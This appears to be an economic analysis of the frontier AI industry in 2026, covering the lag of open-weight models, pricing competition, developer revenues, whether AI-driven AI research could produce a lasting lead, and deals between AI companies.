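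The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that perform equally well. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also tested models on simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the 32-step attack. The gap in 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI did little to optimize the open models' performance, so its results may slightly understate their abilities, and its simulated networks have no active defenders.

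AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI still scored GLM-5.3 slightly below both. A lag shows only how long ago the leaders passed a rival's present level. If the leaders have since sped up, the rival will need longer than that to reach their current level.

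Training a model to the test can also make its lag look shorter than it is. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, or the developer can train it on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight whose questions are secret. The secret tests may cover skills at which open models are weaker, so the difference doesn't prove that developers trained to the test, but it is a good reason to distrust the shortest lag estimates.

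| Source | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months (6 for the best American one) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
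| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models seem to trail the leader by three to four months on broad public tests and by six or more on specialised or secret ones. Closed rivals are closer. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the joint leaders, from Anthropic and OpenAI, on Epoch AI's general index. Earlier in the year, an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months, so at that rate three points is roughly six weeks.

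### What a short lag does to the industry

Suppose a training run costs $3 billion and the model earns $500 million a month above the cost of serving it. The developer breaks even in six months. If rivals catch up after three months and the margin halves, the developer has earned $1.5 billion by then and needs another six months at $250 million a month to earn the rest, so it breaks even in nine months instead.

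| Months before rivals catch up | Monthly margin afterwards | Months to earn back $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Any | 6 |
| 3 | $250 million | 9 |
| 1 | $250 million | 11 |
| 3 | $125 million | 15 |

How far the margin falls depends on how rivals set their prices. Developers would also take longer to recover their spending than the table shows, because the final training run is a small part of research spending. If the $3 billion run required $15 billion of research in total, payback would take 30 months without competition and 57 months with it. No model sells at a high price for that long, so the developer would need far larger sales.

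Rapid imitation can both hinder and encourage consolidation. A company cannot keep a monopoly for long if others match its model within months. But weaker developers may drop out if they can't recover the cost of their training runs, leaving fewer companies even though none has a lasting lead. If the leaders cut back because copying has made frontier training unprofitable, their followers will also have less to learn from.

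The risk of collapse rises when developers borrow or sign compute commitments assuming that high margins will last. In the example, the developer needs three more months of financing, and its suppliers still expect payment on the original dates.

Stable competition is possible if customers keep paying extra for the newest model. Interconnects argues that they will, because closed models keep becoming capable of new, more valuable tasks while open models catch up on the old ones. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models eventually to handle 95% of business queries. Revenue from the remaining 5% would have to fund most frontier training, which is plausible only if those queries are worth far more than the rest.

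Developers can also try to stay ahead for longer by hiding a model's reasoning, selling only to customers whose identity they have checked, or withholding the model altogether. All of these reduce sales. If the developer in the example held rivals off for six months instead of three but lost a fifth of its margin by doing so, payback would still take nine months.

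## How rivals set prices, and whether several can survive

The payback figures for a $3 billion training run are based on the assumption that a developer's margin halves once rivals catch up. The margin could instead vanish or hardly change, depending on how similar the models are, how easily customers can switch, and whether rivals have enough chips to serve the customers they win.

### Identical and different products

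In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that competition between just two sellers can eliminate profits if customers see no difference between their products. If a million tokens cost $5 to generate and one developer charges $10, the other can charge $9.90 and take every customer. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches $5, which leaves nothing to pay for training.

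Differences between the models weaken price competition. If two developers share a market of 100 units, each a million tokens, and a developer charging $1 more than its rival loses only 5 units, the price could settle at $15. Each developer would then sell 50 units at a margin of $10 over the cost of generating them, earning $500. A developer that raised its price to $16 would sell 45 units at a margin of $11 and earn $495. Cutting its price to $14 would also earn it $495, so neither developer gains by changing its price. If customers care less about the differences, the price falls.

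| Units that move for a $1 price gap | Price | Each developer earns | After a fixed cost of $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15 | $500 | $200 profit |
| 10 | $10 | $250 | $50 loss |
| All | $5 | $0 | $300 loss |

A shortage of chips can keep prices up even when models are identical. Suppose two developers each have capacity for only 40 units, and customers want 100 at $5. Neither developer gains by undercutting the other, because it couldn't serve the customers it would win. The price rises until customers want only 80. Moonshot was in this position when it stopped taking subscriptions to Kimi K3. The shortage keeps prices up only until new data centres open.

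### How easily customers move

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, lists what customers would have to rebuild or give up if they switched to a rival: chat histories, connections to company software, and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. Banks and hospitals also want a supplier they can hold liable. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another cost of switching, which applies to long tasks. A developer can cache text it has already processed and charge much less to reuse it, but a customer who moves to a rival in the middle of a task loses that discount.

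Some customers switch despite these costs. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Customers who already use several models can shift work between them more easily.

Routing software sends each request to the cheapest model that should handle it well. A company that buys 100 million tokens at $25 per million pays $2,500. If a router sends 80 million of them to a $1 model, the bill falls to $580, and the developer of the $25 model loses four-fifths of its revenue from that customer without cutting its price. Matsuoka reports that models costing less than $1 per million input tokens handled 18% of requests on OpenRouter in January 2026 and 41% by June.

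A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer, because some models use many more tokens than others. Taboga compares list prices in July 2026 with the cost of running each model through the same set of tests.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
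| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost 30% as much as Fable 5's, but running the test on K3 cost 43% as much as on Fable 5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the best measurements of switching. It combines weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026 with the versions' prices and benchmark scores. After its first few weeks, a typical frontier version lost half its share of spending within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took roughly four-fifths of what it lost. Developers rarely changed the list price of a model already on sale, but the price of a given level of capability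 fell about 70% a year because new models offered more for the money.

Customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a new set of models, a delay Zhang and colleagues attribute to the work of testing and connecting a new model. The speed depends on the task. A frontier version's share of programming work halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play in 29, while its share of translation doesn't fall in the first year.

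Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how customers respond to price is much weaker than their finding that customers follow capability. After allowing for capability, they found that a model version with a 1% higher price had about 0.7% less use. If customers really responded that little, every developer could earn more by raising its prices. Under the usual rule for a profit-maximising seller, the margin as a share of price is one divided by the percentage fall in use from a 1% price rise, so even a 60% margin implies a fall of about 1.7%. They acknowledge that expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The capability finding held up with different sets of benchmarks, and it correctly predicted which uses would see the fastest turnover.

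### Revenues and market shares in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. Anthropic overtook it in 2026, mainly by selling to businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October listed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year.

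| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | About $4.5 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Annualised revenue, around the end of September | $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |

The third-quarter figure for OpenAI is calculated from Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic would still be well ahead if its revenue excluded the cloud providers' cut of its sales.

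OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's plan. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes part of the shortfall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which came out on 17 November. That reception can't explain the flat revenue in the weeks before the release. Part of the $50 billion is also a forecast, because OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

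Shares on OpenRouter change much faster. In late May 2026 Anthropic received about 42% of spending there but processed about 11% of tokens, according to Matsuoka, so its average token cost about six times as much as other companies'. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 23.9% of spending, Huxiu reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 then reached 33.4% in its fourth week on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% in the week to 3 December. By then Google, helped by its new Gemini 4 Neon, had slightly overtaken Anthropic, with 51.5% of spending on the two companies' models, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026).

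OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly software developers who chose it because they want to be able to switch models. Zhang and colleagues note that it leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the AI developers' own apps. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the service handled 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November, at an average price per million of $0.12 for automated agents and $0.41 for human users. Even if every token were sold at the higher price, a year at that volume would bring in less than $4 billion, compared with $81 billion for Anthropic alone.

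Anthropic's large customers have so far stayed and bought more. The research firm Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Existing customers together paid about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. AI use grew extraordinarily fast in that period, so the figure doesn't show how these customers would behave if their budgets stopped growing. Usage on OpenRouter is a better early sign of which models customers prefer when they can easily leave.

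### Sticky and coupled prices

Matsuoka describes two ways prices could change as cheap models improve. Under "sticky" pricing, the best models keep their dollar price because customers value their reliability or are tied to a supplier by contracts and compliance rules. Under "coupled" pricing, routing lowers the price of the best models along with that of the cheap ones. Matsuoka models coupling by fixing the top price at seven times the mass-market price. If the mass-market price falls from $1 to 25 cents, the top price falls from $7 to $1.75 under coupled pricing and stays at $7 under sticky pricing.

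In May 2026 prices looked sticky. Output from Anthropic's Opus models cost about $25 to $30 per million tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.09 to $0.18. Several price cuts followed:

- On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that Luna would otherwise have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on quality for the money.
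- Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, which was 20% below its predecessor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). The larger saving in the title is Anthropic's estimate for typical use.
- Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. This was an introductory offer, and Google planned to raise the price to $4 and $20 on 1 December, the same as Opus 5.5.

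Luna's price cut is a clear case of coupling, but it happened among small models. The price of the best model held steady. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in July, and Huxiu's comparison with Opus 5.5 implies that its successor, Fable 5.1, cost the same. However, customers who could do without the last bit of performance paid much less, because Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of the price.

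Average prices, by contrast, are consistent with coupling, because prices for both open and closed models appear to have fallen while the ratio between them stayed roughly steady. OpenRouter reports that the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. By the end of that period, closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending and 22% of tokens, so their tokens cost roughly ten times as much as those of open-weight models. In mid-2025, according to figures Taboga cites, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, a ratio of about eight. These figures imply that the average price of closed models also fell by almost half or more that year.

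Much of that fall probably comes from a change in what customers buy. Agents reread the same text many times, and a cached token costs about an eighth as much as a new one. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19% to 79% during the year, which would have lowered the average price even without any price cuts. The evidence supports sticky prices for the best models and coupled prices for the rest. But the best models account for a shrinking share of use, and half a year of price changes is too little evidence to assume their prices will stay sticky.

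Further price cuts may also bring in less new business than earlier ones did. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives a measure of how strongly use grew as prices fell, and that measure dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At 1.2, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12% and revenue by only about 1%. Use also grows for reasons unrelated to price, so the true response to price cuts may be weaker. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% while spending didn't grow.

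### Whether several developers can cover their costs

Stable competition requires at least three developers to cover their own costs, and the turnover that Zhang and colleagues measured makes this hard. They calculate that for a version to recover its development cost, its revenue four weeks after launch, scaled up to a year, must be 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. This assumes a 60% margin and a market that grows 2.7-fold to 4.5-fold a year. A version that cost $3 billion would need annualised revenue of about $8 billion to $9 billion within a month. If the market stopped growing, the same version would need about $12.5 billion.

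One hopeful view is that developers take turns in the lead, so each has periods of high sales that pay for its next model. Developers' shares on OpenRouter support this, and company revenue shows the same pattern more weakly. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thought its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% that quarter, then stalled while Anthropic added $10 billion of annualised revenue in October.

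A developer's position also lasts longer than any one model, because data, methods and staff carry over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 40 to 50% a year, far more slowly than a version's share of spending does. This helps a developer survive one weak release. It also means that developers don't automatically take turns in the lead, and a company with several weak releases in a row could fall out of the group.

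Sceptics say the rivalry will last only while investors cover the losses, and for 2025 they were largely right. Zhang and colleagues found that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's revenue, after the cost of running models, covered the value their existing models lost that year, unless the researchers excluded the cost of serving OpenAI's free users. At least three-quarters of what developers spend on new versions replaces capability that rivals have made obsolete, so developers can't dismiss that spending as optional investment in growth.

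By late 2026 the sceptical view no longer fitted Anthropic well. Sacra put the company's operating loss for the first nine months of the year at $1.26 billion, or about 4% of revenue. OpenAI's quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion was still larger than its revenue, and Google and SpaceX can draw on other businesses. The lead does change hands, but only one independent developer is close to covering its costs, so the market doesn't yet meet the test for stable competition. OpenAI's accounts are the most important thing to watch, because they will show whether a second company can cover its costs without a rich parent.

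### What lasting competition would mean

Companies would have strong reasons to sell something different from their rivals. Share prices when Kimi K3 came out provide limited evidence of this. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, whose main products were closest to K3, fell 35% and 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which sell many other products, fell about 1%. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices that week, including a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

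A developer can specialise in work where customers change models less often, though the market is smaller. Role-play customers stay with a model about three times as long as programmers do, but role-play makes up only a tenth of the use that OpenRouter classifies, compared with half for programming.

Companies with many users who pay little or nothing can sell advertising. A subscriber on a flat $20 plan costs more to serve as use grows but brings in no more money, whereas ad revenue could grow with use. In December, OpenAI put its annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion, about 6% of its total revenue. It extrapolated that figure from ad sales on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, so its usual ad revenue is probably lower.

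Bundling a model with office software, cloud services or a coding tool makes the model harder to compare on price and harder to replace. This favours companies such as Google that already sell those products. Independent developers can respond by selling through other companies' products, even a competitor's. On 2 December OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool now owned by Elon Musk's company, and offered it the whole GPT-6 series.

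Regulators would have to supervise several companies, each with its own models and safety procedures. This would take more staff than supervising one, but it would let regulators compare how different developers handle the same risk. If one company failed, its customers would still have alternatives.

The harder problem is the pressure to release quickly. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic brought out cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September. If a version's share halves every twelve weeks because rivals improve, delaying its launch by four weeks for more safety testing could lose it about a fifth of its lifetime share. OpenAI said on 30 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September for safety research, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. A testing requirement would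 reduce this penalty if it applied to all the leading developers at once, but would add to it if it applied to only one.

Regulators would have little reason to control prices. The same capability already costs customers much less each year, and a price cap could remove the margin that funds the next model. Competition authorities would do more good by making it easy for customers to move chat histories and company data to a rival, and checking that large companies don't use bundles to shut out independent developers.

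## Whether AI that does AI research could give one company a lasting lead

Rivals usually catch up with a leading model within months. That could change if the leader's models did much of the research for the next ones, because each better model would speed up work on its successor. Revenue strengthens this feedback loop, since a company with a better model earns more and can buy more compute for experiments and training. The extreme form of the loop, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

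Agents, models that carry out long tasks by running software themselves, already do some AI research. A researcher can ask one to program a change to the training method, test it on a small model and report the result. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage at which agents can build and train models themselves. As Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, Anthropic expects its rivals to develop similar tools, which suggests that it isn't forecasting a lasting lead.

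### When a lead grows

AI that does AI research can widen a company's lead only if it speeds up research greatly, neither a shortage of compute nor slow experiments limit the speed-up, and rivals lack comparable tools.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead when new tools double the speed of its research. Over the next year it makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old speed. A follower without the tools makes 12 months of progress, so the gap grows from three months to 15. If the follower gets the tools after three months, it makes three months of progress before then and 18 in the remaining nine months, which leaves a gap of six months at the old speed. The follower now works at double speed and can do that work in three months, so it is as far behind in time as it was at the start.

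| What the follower gets | Leader's progress after a year | Follower's progress | Gap in ordinary progress | Lag in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 27 months | 12 months | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| The same tools, six months late | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| The same tools, three months late | 27 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Weaker tools (1.5 times the old speed), three months late | 27 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
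| The same tools, three months late, with the speed-up rising to fourfold after six months' use | 39 | 27 | 12 | 3 |

The follower's lag in calendar time keeps growing only while it has no AI research tools or worse ones than the leader. A follower with no such tools falls outside the six-month cut-off after nine months. If the follower repeats each of the leader's steps three months later, the lag stays at three months even as research speeds up. But those three months then cover more progress, so the difference between the two companies' models grows.

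### How much AI speeds up research

**Task speed.** METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran randomised trials of how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. Early-2025 models slowed them down, while later ones sped them up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this method is no longer reliable, because some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to speed up the work. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the trial showed.

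METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

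OpenAI's results for its own research are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The Rundown AI points out that in OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

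In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, according to gentic.news. Staff later informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. Both figures are staff impressions, and producing more code or running more experiments doesn't necessarily make the next model better.

Counts of agents' activity have the same weakness. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*), OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day a human researcher works. Anthropic says that Claude "leads"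 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of these figures measures how much faster models improve, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise less than its activity measures.

**Actual progress.** The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main results:

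- Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than others.
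- AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The finding that progress has sped up is better supported than the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had other causes, possibly including a rapid increase in the compute spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable part of compute budgets. The essay reported a pace of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

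Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

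The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. The prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

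### Why doubling progress takes so much labour

A tenfold gain in researchers' output is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the difference with a rough calculation. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
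2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, results rise with the square root of labour. Tripling them with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labour.
3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour.

Cotra estimates that the first two steps give four to nine times the labour, and the third raises the estimate to about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but the assumptions are loose enough that the match could be a coincidence.

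The square-root rule also makes it difficult for a speed-up to keep growing, because a hundred times the labour improves methods only ten times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in the models must add enough labour to make up for both these diminishing returns and new discoveries getting harder to make.

### What could hold the feedback back

The work that agents can't yet do limits how much they can speed up research. If programming takes 60% of research time and agents do it ten times as fast, research as a whole is only 2.2 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

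Agents may take over the remaining work too. When a model and a researcher each proposed the next step in a research session, the model's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis, and METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

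Compute is a harder limit to overcome, since a thousand good ideas are of little use if there are only enough chips to test ten. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the observed doubling rules out the strongest version of this objection. Compute could still become the main constraint later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs than a developer can afford.

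Agents also need a lot of compute. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. If a thousand researchers each used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual cost would be $5.75 billion. A smaller developer with the same tools might get less of a speed-up because it couldn't afford to run them as much.

The acceleration may also be narrower than METR's headline figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in these areas may be enough to keep the feedback going for a while, because much of AI research is programming and testing. It helps less with choosing a new research direction, where a bad choice can take months to discover.

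The best reason to doubt a lasting lead is that rivals have access to similar tools. OpenAI says it met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google is backing Discovery Loop, a start-up that wants to automate machine-learning research, and that another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for similar work. Companies that are behind can also copy released models and hire the people who built the tools.

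Public rankings show no sign of one company pulling ahead. In March 2026, the top models of the four leading developers were within 22 points of one another on a ranking based on users' votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first to the fourth only 53% of the time. Anthropic's released models were only level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's general index in October, despite a year of faster progress at Anthropic.

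A company could have a larger lead than its released models show if it kept its best tools for its own staff. Anthropic said it had redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks some of its methods are worth protecting. But withholding a model costs revenue, which the company needs for compute. A lasting lead is therefore unlikely while several developers build comparable tools within months of one another. It would be more likely if one company improved its private tools faster than rivals could match them, or if rivals could not afford to run theirs.

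Even a short lead could be decisive if research sped up enough. At twenty times the old speed, a three-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Davidson thinks such an explosion in capability is more likely than before but far from inevitable. The extrapolation assumes that bottlenecks won't slow research, so it is better treated as a serious possibility than as a forecast.

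### Life with a single dominant developer

A dominant developer's prices would depend on how useful the next-best model was. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a business when the leading model does it. A rival's model produces a result worth $70 and costs $10 to use, leaving the business $60 better off. The leader can charge up to $40 before the business prefers the rival. If the rival's result is worth only $30 and still costs $10, the leader can charge up to $80. Older models and open-weight models would still limit the leader's price, but much less if they fell far behind.

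Access to the best model could matter more to customers than its price. A developer with a large lead might stop selling its best model and use it to enter its customers' markets, for example by selling finished software instead of a coding model. Customers can protect themselves somewhat with long contracts and a tested alternative, though no contract would help if the alternative couldn't do the work.

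A dominant developer could pause for safety work without a rival overtaking it. That would remove an important obstacle, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. But a regulator would depend on one company for much of its evidence and expertise. METR's assessment already shows this difficulty. Anthropic could redact the public report, and halfway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Legal powers to demand records would help, but the regulator would still lack a second company for comparison.

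Comparing developers is useful even when a company reports honestly. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, an uncertainty that would not have been visible from Anthropic's data alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate compute. Regulators could require every leading developer to start reporting these measures in the same form now. If one developer became dominant and the others fell behind, regulators could then judge it against that record.

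## How AI companies combine through mergers, hiring deals and compute leases

A developer can also gain on its rivals by taking over their staff, technology or computers. AI companies have done this in four main ways.

| Route | What the buyer gets | What the other company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Weights, staff, chips, customers, contracts and debts | Nothing, since it becomes part of the buyer |
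| Licence and hire | Chosen staff and the right to use the technology | Its product, its customers and the remaining staff |
| Minority stake | Shares, and often a large customer for the investor's chips | Control, if the shares carry few or no votes |
| Compute lease | The use of chips for a set period | Everything else, including ownership of the chips |

Only a full merger automatically ends a company's independence. Hiring deals and compute leases reduce the number of frontier developers only if the company that gave up its staff or chips stops training competitive models.

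### Full mergers

In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX paid in shares. *xAI Blasts Off* describes the main benefit to xAI as better access to finance. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

The merger of SpaceX and xAI didn't change the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX had no frontier model of its own and Musk already ran both companies. But it changed how xAI could leave the market. An independent developer that runs out of money fails publicly, whereas a parent company can shrink its AI division over several years without announcing that it is leaving the market.

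SpaceX then bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in shares, completing the deal on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor relied heavily on other developers' models, so this didn't remove a frontier developer either, but it gave SpaceX control of a product through which its rivals reach programmers.

Some people have proposed merging the leading laboratories, but no two of them have done so.

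### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. The company kept Pi and turned to selling AI to businesses.

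Inflection was probably not at the frontier at the time of the deal. Twelve days earlier, it had released a model that, by its own figures, reached 94% of the average performance of GPT-4, which was then a year old. But Inflection had the money and chips to keep trying to reach the frontier, and the deal ended that attempt.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of the company's 130 staff. Character.AI kept its popular chat app but said it would rely more on other companies' models. It had trained models mainly for entertainment, so the deal took little away from frontier development. Google's gain was partly temporary, because Shazeer has since left for OpenAI.

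Windsurf, which made a coding tool, was split between Google and Cognition. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for a reported $3 billion, but the deal fell through in July 2025. Google immediately paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of the researchers. Three days later Cognition, which makes a rival coding tool, bought the product, the brand and the rest of the business. This left one fewer independent coding company but didn't change the number of frontier developers.

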